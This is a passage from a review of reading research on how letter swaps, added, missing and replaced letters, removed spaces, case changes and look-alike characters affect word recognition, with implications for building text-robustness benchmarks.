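Christianson, Johnson and Rayner (2005) found that swapping letters across the boundary between a word's parts makes the word harder to identify, even when both are inner letters. Rayner and colleagues give the example of *susnhine*, which is harder to read than *sunhsine*. The first swaps the *n* of *sun* with the *s* of *shine*, damaging both parts. The second leaves *sun* intact but splits *sh*, which spells a single sound, so it might have been expected to be harder to read.

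The size of this effect matters for languages like German and Finnish, which write long compounds as single words. Without knowing how many milliseconds these swaps add to reading time compared with other swaps, it is unclear whether a benchmark needs to exclude swaps across the boundaries within compounds. Excluding them would be easy, however, since a program can look up the parts of most compounds in a dictionary.

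Readers seem to use whole morphemes even when these are in the wrong place. *The bestersell effect* tested strings made by moving a word's ending into its interior, such as *bestersell* from *bestseller*. People made more errors on these strings than on control strings and rejected them more slowly, in about 1,059 milliseconds on average. Moving the ending to the front of the string had no such effect. Readers can therefore still connect a string to the original word when one block is misplaced, so counting every letter in that block as a separate error would exaggerate the damage.

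### Many swaps in one word

The rule in the Cambridge email allows much more disorder than the experiments on single swaps tested. The six inner letters of *sidewalk* are all different, so they can be arranged in 720 ways. One is the correct spelling, and the rule permits the other 719. The evidence on swapping two neighbouring inner letters covers only five of those misspellings.

In 2008, Guerrera and Forster used masked priming to test how much a word's letters could be rearranged before it stopped priming the original word. *Sdiwelak*, which swaps three pairs of adjacent inner letters and so misplaces six of the eight letters, still primed SIDEWALK. So did *isdewakl*, which swaps only the first and last pairs. *Isedawkl*, which swaps the letters in all four pairs, produced no significant priming.

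This suggests a limit between six and eight misplaced letters, but the limit reflects the method as much as the reader, because the same fully scrambled strings worked in sandwich priming. Davis and Lupker suggest that briefly flashing the target before the prime may help it withstand competition from similar words.

The priming at six letters does not justify scrambling either, since a good prime can be hard to read. Even a single swap is hard to undo in an isolated word when it moves letters several places, as *limagent* showed. A word with three swaps would presumably be harder, though the context of a sentence might make it readable.

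Asking people to name a scrambled word would show whether they can recover it, and the oldest experiment on the subject did this. In 1958, Bruner and O'Dowd gave people strings like *avitaion* and asked them to deduce the base word, here *aviation* (described in Perea, Marcet and colleagues, 2022, *Reading about a RELO-VUTION*). Later researchers mostly used lexical decision and priming, which are better suited to studying how the mind codes letter order. As a result, there is much more evidence about which scrambles resemble a word than about which ones people can solve.

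The evidence is also weak for letter swaps combined with other alterations. *Reading without spaces* describes two earlier studies that swapped letters in text without spaces between words, and their findings contradict each other. Until someone resolves this, a benchmark that combines several kinds of alteration needs its own test with readers.

### How often people miss a swap

In the simulated drive by Mirault and Grainger, people accepted 11% to 16% of strings with swapped letters as words. Other experiments have found much higher rates. In *Transposed-letter effects as a function of the location of transpositions*, Massol, Perea and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted 33% of strings with swapped letters and 10% of those with replaced letters.

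In an online experiment, 84 native French speakers kept their eyes on a cross in the middle of the screen. A six-letter string appeared for 150 milliseconds, positioned so that the cross fell on its second or fifth letter, and was then covered by a row of hash marks. Participants decided whether they had seen a French word. Half the strings were real words. The rest were words with two neighbouring consonants swapped, as in *asbent* for *absent*, or replaced, as in *alpent*, in positions 2 and 3 or positions 4 and 5. The same change could therefore be where the person was looking or a few letters away.

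Distance from the point of gaze strongly affected how often people accepted swaps as words, but hardly affected replacements. People accepted 20% of the strings when the swap was near and 45% when it was far. When Massol and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99 new participants and capital letters, people accepted the far swaps on 54% of trials. The table shows these results alongside those of two other studies.

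| Words and display | Swapped letters accepted | Replaced letters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| French, lower case, change near gaze | 20.3% | 8.9% |
| French, lower case, change far from gaze | 45.2% | 10.2% |
| French, capitals, change near gaze | 23.1% | 6.8% |
| French, capitals, change far from gaze | 53.8% | 12.5% |
| Spanish, on one line | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Spanish, split over two lines | 26.8% | 10.9% |
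| English, normal layout | 41.2% | 12.5% (one letter replaced) |
| English, letters stacked by syllable | 14.9% | 5.0% (one letter replaced) |

The Spanish figures come from Perea and colleagues, who showed 32 students words averaging nearly nine letters. The swapped consonants had a vowel between them, as in the English *relovution*. Each string stayed on the screen for up to 2.1 seconds, yet the students accepted a third of the swaps. The students accepted somewhat fewer when a hyphen and a line break separated the swapped letters, but the effect was still large.

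The English figures are from an earlier study by Lee and Taft, which Perea and colleagues describe. Lee and Taft used strings like *widsom*. In one version, they stacked the letters of each syllable in a block, as Korean writing does. Errors dropped to about a third with this layout, but correct responses took close to 1,700 milliseconds instead of less than 700. An unfamiliar layout may simply force people to look more carefully.

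Massol and colleagues attribute their result to blurred vision. Letters are harder to make out away from the point of gaze, and their neighbours crowd them, so a reader is less sure which of two letters came first. This uncertainty makes *asbent* look more like *absent*, but it doesn't do the same for *alpent*, which has the wrong letters in any order. Massol and colleagues claim only that vision explains part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because an experiment cited by Perea and colleagues found the effect in people reading braille.

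Readers of French, Spanish and English recognize words best when they look slightly left of the middle, so they should miss more swaps towards the end of a long word. A post hoc analysis by Perea and colleagues fits this prediction. For words on one line, the gap in errors between swapped and replaced letters was 24 percentage points when the swap was early, as in *liretatura* for *literatura*, 28 when it came one letter later, and 48 when it came later still, as in *oblitagorio* for *obligatorio*. But the words with late swaps also tended to be longer, so they may have been easier to recognize for other reasons.

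These percentages don't measure how often people would overlook swaps in everyday reading. Massol and colleagues let participants see the text only briefly, whereas normal readers can look again. They also used only consonant swaps, which tend to produce the largest effects. Both choices raise the rate of overlooked swaps. But all the participants, like those in the driving study, were looking for non-words, which lowers it.

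A person who accepts *asbent* as a word has most likely read it as *absent*, which suggests that the swap preserved the meaning. A rejection rate of 67% is weak evidence about how many people failed to recognize the word, since a reader can notice a swap and still recognize the original.

### From the cheapest swap to the costliest

Because the experiments used different words and tasks, the order below is secure only where a single experiment compared the swaps in question.

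1. Two neighbouring inner letters of the same kind, as in *faeture*. The Durham students lost 11% of their reading speed to inner swaps of all kinds, so this one probably costs slightly less. Recovery rates are missing here and for every other entry.
2. A neighbouring inner consonant and vowel, as in *fromat*. This slows sentence reading more than the first kind, although priming showed no corresponding difference.
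3. Neighbouring inner letters on either side of a morpheme boundary, as in *susnhine*. These cost more than swaps inside a morpheme. A direct comparison with *fromat* is missing, so the second and third entries could change places.
4. Inner letters with one or two others between them, as in *limagent* and *lieamgnt*. The cost rises with the distance, and people often fail to recognize the word when it stands alone. How these swaps compare with neighbouring swaps at the end of a word is unknown.
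5. The last two letters, as in *problme*, which reduced reading speed by 26%.
6. The first two letters, as in *rpoblem*, which reduced it by 36%.
7. The first and third letters, as in *orpblem*. This was the most disruptive swap in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, but a reading speed comparable to the Durham figures is missing.
8. Several swaps in one word, as in *sdiwelak* or *isedawkl*. Its place at the bottom is a guess, because the evidence consists of priming effects and informal judgements. Reading times in sentences are missing, and a word with two mild inner swaps may well be easier than *rpoblem*.

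## Added, missing and replaced letters

Typing errors other than swaps change which letters a word contains. They happen when a finger hits two keys at once, misses a key or hits the wrong one. Edit distance counts an added, missing or replaced letter as one edit and a swap of two neighbouring letters as two. If it measured how much an error disrupts reading, swaps would be the most disruptive of the four.

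### Four ways to damage *design*

In *A behavioral database for masked form priming*, Adelman, Johnson and colleagues (2014) tested all four alterations on the same words. They ran one masked priming experiment with 28 kinds of prime at 14 universities, and analysed the responses of 924 people to 420 six-letter words. With this much data, a difference of 2.9 milliseconds between two kinds of prime was statistically significant, whereas a typical priming experiment needs a difference of about 10 milliseconds.

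The table gives the average time people took to recognize a word like DESIGN after each prime. They took 634 milliseconds when the prime was the word itself and 677 when it was a string of unrelated letters.

| Alteration | Edits | At the start | Inside | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2 | *edsign* 648 ms | *desgin* 646 ms | *desing* 645 ms |
| Missing letter | 1 | not tested | *dsign* 648 ms | *desig* 643 ms |
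| Extra letter | 1 | *mdesign* 650 ms | *desrign* 648 ms | *designl* 644 ms |
| Replaced letter | 1 | *pesign* 648 ms | *desihn* 654 ms | *desigj* 648 ms |

Inside the word, a swap, a missing letter and an extra letter each slowed responses by 11 to 14 milliseconds compared with the intact prime, and these effects did not differ significantly. A replaced letter slowed responses by 20 milliseconds. The swap, which counts as two edits, was therefore at least as mild as any of the single edits, and one of those, the replacement, was clearly the worst.

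The delays differ more among strings that are all two edits away from *design*. Swapping two inner letters (*desgin*) added 11 milliseconds, inserting the same new letter twice (*deshhign*) added 17, removing two letters (*degn*) added 18, inserting two different letters (*desaxign*) added 23, and replacing two letters (*dewvgn*) added 28. A benchmark that allows two edits would accept all five strings.

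Replacing a letter removes the right one and adds a wrong one, which probably explains why it disrupts reading the most. The delay is 20 milliseconds, longer than for a missing letter or an extra letter alone but shorter than the two combined.

As with *avacitno*, a string can be a good prime without being readable. Half a word, such as *des*, slowed responses by only 17 milliseconds, much less than *dewvgn* did, but in a message it could mean *design*, *desert* or *desk*.

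### Extra letters

A superset prime contains all of a word's letters in order, plus some others. Van Assche and Grainger (2006) used *juastice* and *jusstice* as primes for JUSTICE. According to the summary of that study in *An ERP investigation of orthographic priming with superset primes* (Ktori, Midgley and colleagues, 2015), primes with one or two extra letters helped about as much as the word itself. Primes were significantly less effective only when they had three extra letters.

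The experiments had about 40 participants each, who saw 15 words with each kind of prime. Trifonova and Adelman (2022), in *Repeated letters increase the ambiguity of strings*, suspect that these experiments were too small to detect a slowdown from an extra letter or two, and the experiments that followed them support this. Welvaert, Farioli and Grainger (2008), in *Graded Effects of Number of Inserted Letters in Superset Priming*, added one to four letters to words, as in *tanble* for *table*. The slowdown increased linearly with the number of added letters and did not depend on the length of the word. When they pooled their data with those of two other studies, the slowdown was 11 milliseconds per letter. The two different letters added in *desaxign* slowed readers by nearly the same amount, about 12 milliseconds each.

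In this type of experiment, the whole range from the best prime to a useless one is only around 50 milliseconds, so the 11 milliseconds for each extra letter is about a fifth of it.

An extra letter could disrupt reading by displacing the other letters or by being a letter that doesn't belong. Ktori and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing *maurkdet* with *ma-rk-et* as primes for MARKET. The hyphens displace the letters of *market* as far as the extra letters do, but without adding wrong letters. In sandwich priming with 20 participants, the word itself sped up responses by 47 milliseconds compared with unrelated primes, the hyphenated version by 31 and the version with extra letters by 19. By these figures, the extra letters reduced priming by 28 milliseconds, of which 16 came from displacement and 12 from the wrong letters themselves.

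The split is rough, because each kind of prime had its own unrelated comparison strings. When the related primes are compared directly, responses were 9 milliseconds slower after *maurkdet* than after *ma-rk-et*. The participants' brain waves are consistent with the split, though. The effect of primes with extra letters appeared later than the effect of hyphenated primes, and then reversed at some electrodes. Ktori and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong letters count against a word.

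Few studies seem to have tested how people read whole sentences with extra letters, so we can only guess how much *tanble* would slow a reader in running text. The delay is almost certainly more than 11 milliseconds. An inner swap adds about 11 milliseconds in the DESIGN data, but each one added roughly 70 when the Durham students read sentences. If extra letters follow the same pattern, they would also slow a reader several times more than the priming figures suggest.

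### Letters the word already has

The effect of adding or leaving out a letter depends heavily on which letter it is. In *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, Adelman and Trifonova (2026) started from words of seven to nine letters in which one letter occurs twice, such as *rejects*. They added a new letter or a copy of one already in the word. They also left out one of the two repeated letters or a letter that occurs only once. In one experiment, 88 students decided without a time limit whether the resulting strings were words. The table shows how often they wrongly said yes.

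| Alteration | Letter that also occurs elsewhere in the word | Letter that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | *rejectcs* 31% | *rejectas* 6% |
| Missing letter | *rjects* 24% | *rejecs* 12% |

When a word already contained a *c*, people missed an extra *c* about five times as often as an extra *a*. They missed the extra *c* about as often as swapped letters, which people accepted on a third of trials in the experiments by Massol and colleagues. One explanation is that readers can mistake the extra *c* for the original until they have registered both. Trifonova and Adelman found something similar with meaningless strings. They flashed a string such as *dratien*, then asked people to pick it out from a pair. People were more likely to choose the wrong string if its extra letter was a copy (*drartien*) than if it was new (*draltien*).

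Words with a repeated letter outnumber those without one in English, French and Dutch. A program that inserts random letters will therefore often insert a copy of a letter already in the word. As a result, two sentences from the same benchmark, each with one insertion, can differ widely in how many readers notice the error.

Adelman and Trifonova suggest that people reject a near-word such as *rejectas* by first retrieving the real word and then checking the spelling against it. If so, most of the 94% who said "not a word" had recognized *rejects*. Adelman and Trifonova also suspect that readers seldom check spelling this way in ordinary life, since they often don't notice a misspelling that has slowed them down.

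Stretched spellings in informal writing, like *greaaat*, repeat a letter right next to the original. The closest evidence on them comes from priming. In Van Assche and Grainger's data, response times after *jusstice* and *juastice* differed by only 2 milliseconds. Responses were 6 milliseconds faster after *deshhign* than after *desaxign*, even though *h* isn't a letter in *design*.

### Missing letters

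One would expect a missing letter to disrupt reading more than an extra one, because the reader can ignore an extra letter and still have all the original ones, while a missing letter has to be inferred. For example, *hose* could be *house* or *horse* with a letter left out, or it could be correct.

The experiments do not support this. In the DESIGN data, a missing inner letter caused a delay of 13 milliseconds and an extra one caused a delay of 14. Adelman and Trifonova's students accepted 18% of the strings with a missing letter and 19% of those with an extra one. In a same-different priming experiment with the same strings, responses were even slightly faster after primes with a missing letter (611 milliseconds) than after primes with an extra one (620).

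Strings with letters missing, which psychologists call subset primes, can still speed up responses to the full word. Peressotti and Grainger (1999), in *The role of letter identity and letter position in orthographic priming*, showed 28 French students *blcn* for 33 milliseconds before BALCON (balcony). Responses were 27 milliseconds faster than after four unrelated consonants. When wrong consonants replaced the two missing vowels, as in *bslcrn*, the advantage shrank to 12 milliseconds and was no longer significant, even though every remaining letter of *balcon* was in its correct position. The difference between 27 and 12 milliseconds was not significant either, so this experiment alone would not prove that omitting a letter preserves more priming than replacing it with a wrong one.

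In a smaller experiment in the same paper, eight participants recognized JOUR (day) faster after seeing J++R for 50 milliseconds than after seeing JKZR for as long. They recognized it no faster after JKZR than without a prime. Peressotti and Grainger propose that the letters a prime shares with the word help recognition, the wrong letters hinder it, and the two effects cancel out in JKZR. The order of the shared letters also matters. In a further experiment, *blcn* gave an advantage of 20 milliseconds, while *bcln* and *nlcb* gave advantages of only 5 and 7, neither of which was significant.

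Adelman and Trifonova describe a model that could explain why a missing letter interferes so little with recognizing a word. In the model, a reader identifies the letters of a string one by one, in random order, over a few dozen milliseconds. Early on, the reader can't distinguish a missing letter from one not yet identified, so its absence isn't evidence against the word. A wrong letter is evidence against the word as soon as the reader identifies it.

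This explanation fits a prime that vanishes after 50 milliseconds. It doesn't apply to someone reading a misspelled word in a comment, who has time to see every letter and must work out which one is missing. Priming therefore probably makes missing letters look more harmless than they are, and the expected order could well reappear if people had to name the word. *Brd* keeps three letters of *bird* in the right order, but *bread*, *board* and *beard* also contain those letters in that order. Until someone has compared recovery rates for missing and extra letters, benchmark designers can at least count how many dictionary words would produce the same damaged string, and drop the item if the sentence doesn't make clear which one is meant.

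### Replaced letters in running text

Of the three alterations, only replacements have reading times for continuous text. In 1975, Keith Rayner and J. S. Kaiser replaced letters at the beginning, middle or end of words with similar-looking or dissimilar ones, and had people read what they called mutilated text. Rayner and colleagues give the results as multiples of the normal reading time.

| Letters replaced | Similar-looking letters | Dissimilar letters |
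|---|---|---|
| Inner | *pncblem* 2 times | *prkylem* 3 times |
| Last | *problnc* 2 times | *problky* 3 times |
| First | *qroblem* 2.5 times | *fyoblem* 4 times |

Comprehension also suffered in every condition except the one with similar-looking inner letters. (*Qroblem* is an odd example, since it replaces one letter where the others replace two. Either the first letter is even more important than the table suggests or the example is inexact.)

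The Durham swaps were much less disruptive. Even swaps at the beginning of a word score only 1.56 on the same scale. *Probelm* and *prkylem* are both two substitutions away from *problem*, but swapping letters, as in *probelm*, added 12% to the reading time, while replacing them, as in *prkylem*, added 200%.

The two experiments are three decades apart, and Rayner and colleagues do not mention what share of the words in the 1975 texts had replaced letters. In the Durham experiment, about 40% of the words had swapped letters. A difference in that share can't explain much of the gap, because even if every word had swapped letters and reading time had risen in proportion, inner swaps would have added about 30%.

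Rayner and colleagues conclude that readers need a word's actual letters and can't rely on context alone. If context were enough, people would have guessed *problem* from the sentence whichever letters were in the middle. The benefit of similar-looking letters also shows that a replacement can be partly right. An *n* in place of an *r* keeps the stem and the start of the arch, but edit distance counts it the same as any other replacement.

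As with swaps, reading times are a better guide than priming data to the effect of position. In the DESIGN experiment, a wrong first letter slowed responses by 14 milliseconds and a wrong inner letter by 20, which surprised Adelman and colleagues. In continuous text, however, wrong letters at the beginning of a word disrupted reading the most.

Replacing a single inner letter probably disrupts reading much less than the table implies. In the experiment by You and colleagues, the Finnish participants coped well with one replaced letter and much less well with two. For words of seven or eight letters, one replaced inner letter seems a fair limit unless the benchmark has human readers check its items.

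### Spelling by ear

Some misspellings change several letters but keep the word's pronunciation. *Brane* and *brafe* are each two edits away from *brain*, but only *brane* sounds the same, so a reader can identify the intended word by sounding it out.

Adelman and colleagues did not use respellings like *brane* as primes, but two of their results suggest that sound plays a part. Of the word properties they tested, the best predictor of how much a word benefits from a damaged prime was how different it sounds from its 20 closest neighbours, measured by the number of speech sounds that would have to change. Words that sound like few others benefited most. Once the analysis included this measure, the number of similarly spelled words no longer predicted the benefit.

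The correlation was weak (0.24), and all the properties together explained only about 8% of the differences between words. Adelman and colleagues suggest that people may partly decide by sound whether a string is a word. They also suggest that the measure may just happen to capture groups of letters like *sh*, which readers may treat as units. Trifonova and Adelman mention other experiments in which sound contributed to priming in the same-different task, which some researchers had thought depended only on letters.

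The other result comes from a spelling test that the same participants took afterwards. They saw 42 words that are hard to spell and 40 typical misspellings, including *benafit*, *refrences* and *tounge*, and had to decide whether each was correct. The instructions warned them that the items were difficult and stressed accuracy over speed. They got 78% right, where guessing would give 50%. The score combines two kinds of error, accepting a misspelling and rejecting a correct word, but the first must have been common. Anyone who takes *benafit* for the correct spelling has read it without difficulty.

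Readers can't reliably tell a word's meaning from its sound when several words share that sound. *Rane* could be *rain*, *rein* or *reign*, and a reader needs the rest of the sentence to choose. Readers also need to know how English letters usually sound and to understand the writer's accent.

### Spaces taken out and put in

A space is a character, so deleting one is a single edit. *Reading without spaces* shows how much readers depend on spaces. French speakers read seven-word sentences, with or without spaces, in which three words were either intact or had two neighbouring inner consonants swapped. One group read silently while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then rated how hard each kind of text was. Another group read aloud.

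| Text | Silent reading time per sentence | Difficulty (0 to 100) | Speed aloud (words per minute) | Target words read aloud correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,875 ms | 1 | 157 | 98.8% |
| Swapped letters | 2,107 ms | 19 | 133 | 94.3% |
| No spaces | 3,198 ms | 30 | 103 | 85.3% |
| Both | 3,504 ms | 69 | 72 | 69.8% |

Taking out the spaces made silent reading 71% slower, at the upper end of the 40% to 70% that earlier studies had found. It also allows an unusually clean test of edit distance. Deleting the six spaces in a sentence takes six edits, and so does swapping two letters in each of three words. The missing spaces cost 1,323 milliseconds and the swaps 232. With the same people and the same sentences, one set of six edits was nearly six times as costly as the other. (The swaps come to 77 milliseconds per altered word, close to the estimate of 70 for inner swaps in Durham.)

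Readers use spaces to decide where to look next. Without spaces, they make shorter jumps, land nearer the beginnings of words and often look at a word again before moving on. They also have to identify each word to find out where it ends. Accordingly, people with better spelling and vocabulary read unspaced sentences aloud faster and more accurately than others did, but had no such advantage with normally spaced sentences.

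The 85% figure for words read correctly understates how legible unspaced text is. Each sentence disappeared after four seconds, when the recording also stopped, and any words a participant had not reached counted as errors. At 103 words per minute, seven words take slightly more than four seconds, so many of the errors may be words that participants did not have time to read.

The deadline matters less for the normally spaced sentences with swaps, where the 94% figure approximates the rate at which readers recover words with swapped inner consonants in context. It may slightly understate that rate, because the most common mistake was to pronounce the misspelling as written, which readers can do even when they know the intended word.

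The two alterations also make each other worse. Swaps added 232 milliseconds per sentence when the text had spaces and 306 when it didn't, and the difficulty rating for the combination, 69, is well above the sum of the separate ratings. Combined alterations therefore need their own test with readers.

Evidence about spaces inside words is much thinner. The nearest measurement is for hyphens, where the two in *ma-rk-et* reduced priming by 16 milliseconds. A hyphen shows that the word continues, whereas a space normally marks its end, so *mar ket* should mislead readers more than *mar-ket* does, but reading times for such words in sentences are missing. *Reading without spaces* describes an earlier experiment in which Johnson and Eisler widened the gaps between all letters to match those between words. Swapped letters then disrupted reading much more on nearly every measure of time, although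 they did not test whether this increase was significant. Readers seem to need the gaps between words to be wider than the gaps within them.

Adding a single space can also turn one word into two others. *The result is notable* becomes *The result is not able*, which contains no misspelling for a reader to correct. A program that splits words at random should therefore look up both halves in a dictionary and split somewhere else if both are words.

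## Word shape, letter case and look-alike characters

Experiments suggest that a robustness test can use capitals fairly freely but should be careful about replacing letters, even with others of the same height. This is nearly the reverse of what would follow if readers recognized a word by its outline. That theory is the usual version of the claim that people read a word as a whole, which the Cambridge email used to explain jumbled reading. Letters like *h* and *t* rise above the others, *p* and *g* hang below the line, and *a* and *n* do neither, so *that* and *gone* have different outlines. Capitals destroy the outline, but replacing a letter with another of the same height preserves it.

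In *The Science of Word Recognition*, Larson traces the theory to the psychologist James Cattell, who proposed it in 1886. Larson, also a psychologist, had joined a Microsoft team working on text for screens and found that his colleagues, like many typographers, firmly believed that readers recognize words by their outlines. He first presented his review to a conference of typographers in September 2003, the month the Cambridge email spread.

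### The case for outlines

Cattell's evidence was what psychologists now call the word superiority effect. People identify a letter more accurately when it is part of a word than when it stands alone or in a meaningless string. In 1969, Reicher flashed strings of letters and then asked which of two letters, such as D or K, had been there. People were right about the D more often after WORD than after ORWD. According to the outline theory, they recognized the familiar shape of WORD and deduced afterwards that it contained a D. (In capitals, as Larson prints the example, WORD has the outline of a plain rectangle, which makes it odd evidence for this theory.)

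Supporters of the word-shape theory could also cite the effects of letter case. People read ordinary lower-case text 5% to 10% faster than text in capitals, which are all the same height. Text in alternating case, LiKe ThIs, is harder to read than either, and it gives every word an unfamiliar outline.

The most persuasive finding came from a proofreading task in which people read a passage for comprehension and marked any misspellings they noticed. They missed 13% of misspellings that kept the word's outline, such as *tesf* for *test*, but only 7% of those that changed it, such as *tesc*.

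### Why most researchers rejected it

Larson explains each of these findings without relying on word outlines. In 1977, McClelland and Johnson repeated the letter test with made-up but pronounceable strings. People recognized letters better in *mave* than in *amve*, although nobody can have a familiar outline for *mave*. The advantage of words therefore seems to come from common letter sequences. Larson attributes the slower reading of capitals to lack of practice, since people who have to read a lot of text in capitals eventually read it as fast as lowercase. In 1979, Adams found that alternating case disrupted made-up words as much as real ones, so the loss of a familiar outline can't be the reason for the disruption.

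The proofreading result could be due to letter height or letter similarity, because an *f* is as tall as a *t* and also looks like one, while a *c* is shorter and looks different. In 1984, Paap, Newsome and Noel separated the two factors by replacing the *h* in *than* in four ways. The table shows how many of the misspellings people missed.

| Replacement | Keeps the outline | Changes the outline |
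|---|---|---|
| Looks like *h* | *tban* 15% | *tnan* 19% |
| Doesn't look like *h* | *tdan* 8% | *tman* 10% |

On average, people missed 17% of the similar letters and 9% of the dissimilar ones. Keeping the outline made no significant difference, and the small difference observed was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

Eye tracking provides more direct evidence. In 1975, Rayner compared previews of a word that were shown before readers saw it correctly spelled. In the sentence beginning *The old captain put the chart on the*, the preview of *chart* was one of four strings.

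| Preview | What it shares with *chart* | Time spent on *chart* |
|---|---|---|
| *chart* | Everything | 210 ms |
| *chovt* | Three letters and the outline | 240 ms |
| *chyft* | Three letters | 280 ms |
| *ebovf* | The outline | 300 ms |

*Ebovf* has the same outline as *chart*, yet it was the least useful preview. Rayner did not include a preview that shared neither letters nor outline with *chart*, so *ebovf* may not have helped at all. Larson concedes that the 40-millisecond difference between *chovt* and *chyft* leaves outlines some role. But letter similarity could again be responsible, because the *o* and *v* in *chovt* resemble the *a* and *r* they replace, while the *y* and *f* in *chyft* do not.

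A further test used CHART as the preview, and readers spent no longer on *chart* than they did after the lower-case preview. Capitals change the word's outline and the look of most of its letters, so readers must be taking in mainly the identity of the letters, whatever their form, before their eyes reach the word.

In another experiment, readers saw only part of the text to the right of where they were looking, with every letter beyond that part replaced by an x. They read 207 words per minute with three letters visible, and 212 when they could always see the whole current word, an average of 3.7 visible letters. With nine letters visible they read 308 words per minute, and with two whole words visible they read 309. Seeing a word's complete outline added almost nothing beyond the effect of the extra letters.

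Larson concludes that readers identify all the letters of a word at the same time and use them to find the word, and that outlines are "no longer a viable model". The theory that readers recognize words by their outlines survives partly through miscitation. Some typographers call a word's outline a *bouma*, after a psychologist whose own model of word recognition was based on letters in their positions. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, cites Larson's review for the claim that people recognize words mainly by matching whole shapes, the view Larson wrote it to refute.

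### How much letters, shape and context contribute

The experiments in Larson's review mostly test whether readers use word outlines. In *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, Pelli and Tillman (2007) instead measured how much letters, word shape and context each contribute to a person's reading speed. They altered text in three ways, each meant to remove one of these sources of information and leave the other two intact.

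- Replacing letters with similar-looking ones removed the letters.
- Alternating the case removed the word shape.
- Scrambling the order of the words removed the context.

Eleven people aged 17 to 25, including Tillman, read passages from a murder mystery with all eight combinations of these alterations, from none to all three. Each trial showed six words one after another in the same place, and the reader then said them aloud without time pressure. The computer adjusted the speed of presentation to find the reading rate, defined as the speed at which the reader got 80% of the words right.

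Pelli and Tillman found that a simple sum describes the results:

R = *L* + *W* + *S*

Here *R* is the reading rate in words per minute, *L* is the contribution of letters, *W* that of word shape and *S* that of sentence context. Each alteration sets its own term to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The three terms were fitted separately for each reader. The averages were 245 for letters, 64 for word shape and 87 for context, or 62%, 16% and 22% of the total.

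| Alterations | Measured rate | Rate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | 396 |
| Alternating case | 339 | 332 |
| Scrambled word order | 291 | 309 |
| Alternating case, scrambled order | 250 | 245 |
| Replaced letters | 135 | 151 |
| Replaced letters, scrambled order | 93 | 64 |
| Replaced letters, alternating case | 91 | 87 |
| All three | 50 | 0 |

The typical error for a single reader was 22 words per minute. The largest error is in the last row, where readers should have been unable to read anything but still read 50 words per minute. Pelli and Tillman attribute this to letters that were left unchanged, because their program sometimes replaced a letter with itself and some letters had no substitute.

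Alternating case slowed reading by 41 to 62 words per minute in all four comparisons, so the contributions of letters, word shape and context add up. This is surprising because if readers used all three on every word, two of them would often identify the same word, and losing word shape would matter more once the letters were gone. Pelli and Tillman infer that the three processes handle different words. Readers use shape mostly for short, common words like *and*, which many people can make out from the corner of their eye, and letters for most of the others.

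Context fits this additive pattern less well. Scrambling the word order slowed reading by 110 words per minute in otherwise normal text and by 89 in alternating case, but by only about 42 when letters were replaced. Pelli and Tillman dismiss the discrepancy as too small to matter, and it narrowly loses significance once they correct for the number of tests. It could matter for a robustness test, because it may mean that context adds least to reading speed when letters are replaced, which is when readers most need it.

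They also tested one participant on printed pages, where letters contributed 55% of her reading speed when she read silently and 56% when she read aloud. This suggests that letters' large share isn't caused by showing words one at a time.

### A different meaning of "word shape"

The 16% contribution that Pelli and Tillman give for word shape does not contradict Larson, because they define shape by crowding rather than by outline. Crowding is the difficulty of telling letters apart when they are too close together for their distance from the point of gaze. If you look well to the side of a word, you can see that something is there but cannot isolate its letters. Pelli and Tillman define word shape as whatever you can still see, so two strings have the same shape if they look identical under these conditions.

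To find suitable replacements, Pelli and Tillman displayed a letter and a candidate substitute well away from the point of gaze, each between the same two neighbours, and kept the pairs that the observer could not tell apart. The letters in such a pair match in blurred inner detail as well as in height, whereas an outline records only height. The difference is smaller in practice than in theory, since Pelli and Tillman admit that their list of substitutes turned out much like earlier lists based on height.

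Both accounts can therefore be right. Paap and his colleagues found that readers miss letters that look alike, and such letters largely preserve the word's shape as Pelli and Tillman define it. Both accounts also give letters the main role.

The 16% is less certain than the 62%, because it assumes that alternating case removes only word shape. Alternating case disrupted even Adams's made-up words, which had no familiar shape. Perhaps mixing large and small letters makes the letters themselves harder to identify. If so, alternating case should have had a much smaller effect once Pelli and Tillman had replaced the letters. It didn't, but their replacement was incomplete.

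The most useful result for test builders is that replacing letters cut the reading rate by two-thirds, even though the replacements were designed to preserve word shape. When Pelli and Tillman replaced every letter that had a substitute, readers in some conditions could not name as many as 80% of the words at any speed. A benchmark that swaps letters for others of the same general shape can therefore make text illegible as well as slow to read.

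### Changing only the case

Alternating case is mild by comparison. It lowered the reading rate by 15% in this experiment and by 21% in an earlier one that Pelli and Tillman cite. The 15% drop is equivalent to about 27 extra milliseconds per word. Each inner swap added about 70 milliseconds for the Durham students, but the methods were too different for an exact comparison.

Edit distance can greatly overstate how much a change of case matters to readers. A program that treats capitals as separate characters counts three substitutions between *success* and *sUcCeSs*, the same number as between *success* and *sarcens*. Ignoring case reduces the first distance to zero, which is closer to what readers experience.

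Changing the case of letters can still change the message. *Polish* and *polish* are different words, as are *US* and *us*. Online, alternating capitals often signal that the writer is mocking someone, and text entirely in capitals can come across as shouting, which raises the same problem as *greaaat*.

### Digits and symbols that look like letters

In leet, a style of writing used on the internet, digits replace letters they resemble, such as 4 for A. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested it in 2008 on Spanish students who had never come across it. They took 240 words of six to eight letters, replaced at least three letters in each, and showed each altered word for 50 milliseconds as a prime. The table gives the average response times to words like MATERIAL.

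| Prime | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 651 ms | 558 ms |
| Look-alike digits (M4T3R14L) | 655 ms | 563 ms |
| Look-alike symbols (MΔT€R!ΔL) | 649 ms | 556 ms |
| Other symbols (M□T%R?□L) | not tested | 581 ms |
| Other digits (M6T2R76L) | not tested | 599 ms |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 668 ms | 607 ms |

Primes with look-alike characters worked about as well as the word itself, even with three or more replacements. Primes with ordinary letters as replacements worked worst. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong letter is evidence against a word while a gap is not. A square or a percent sign isn't a letter, so it gives the reader little reason to think of another word.

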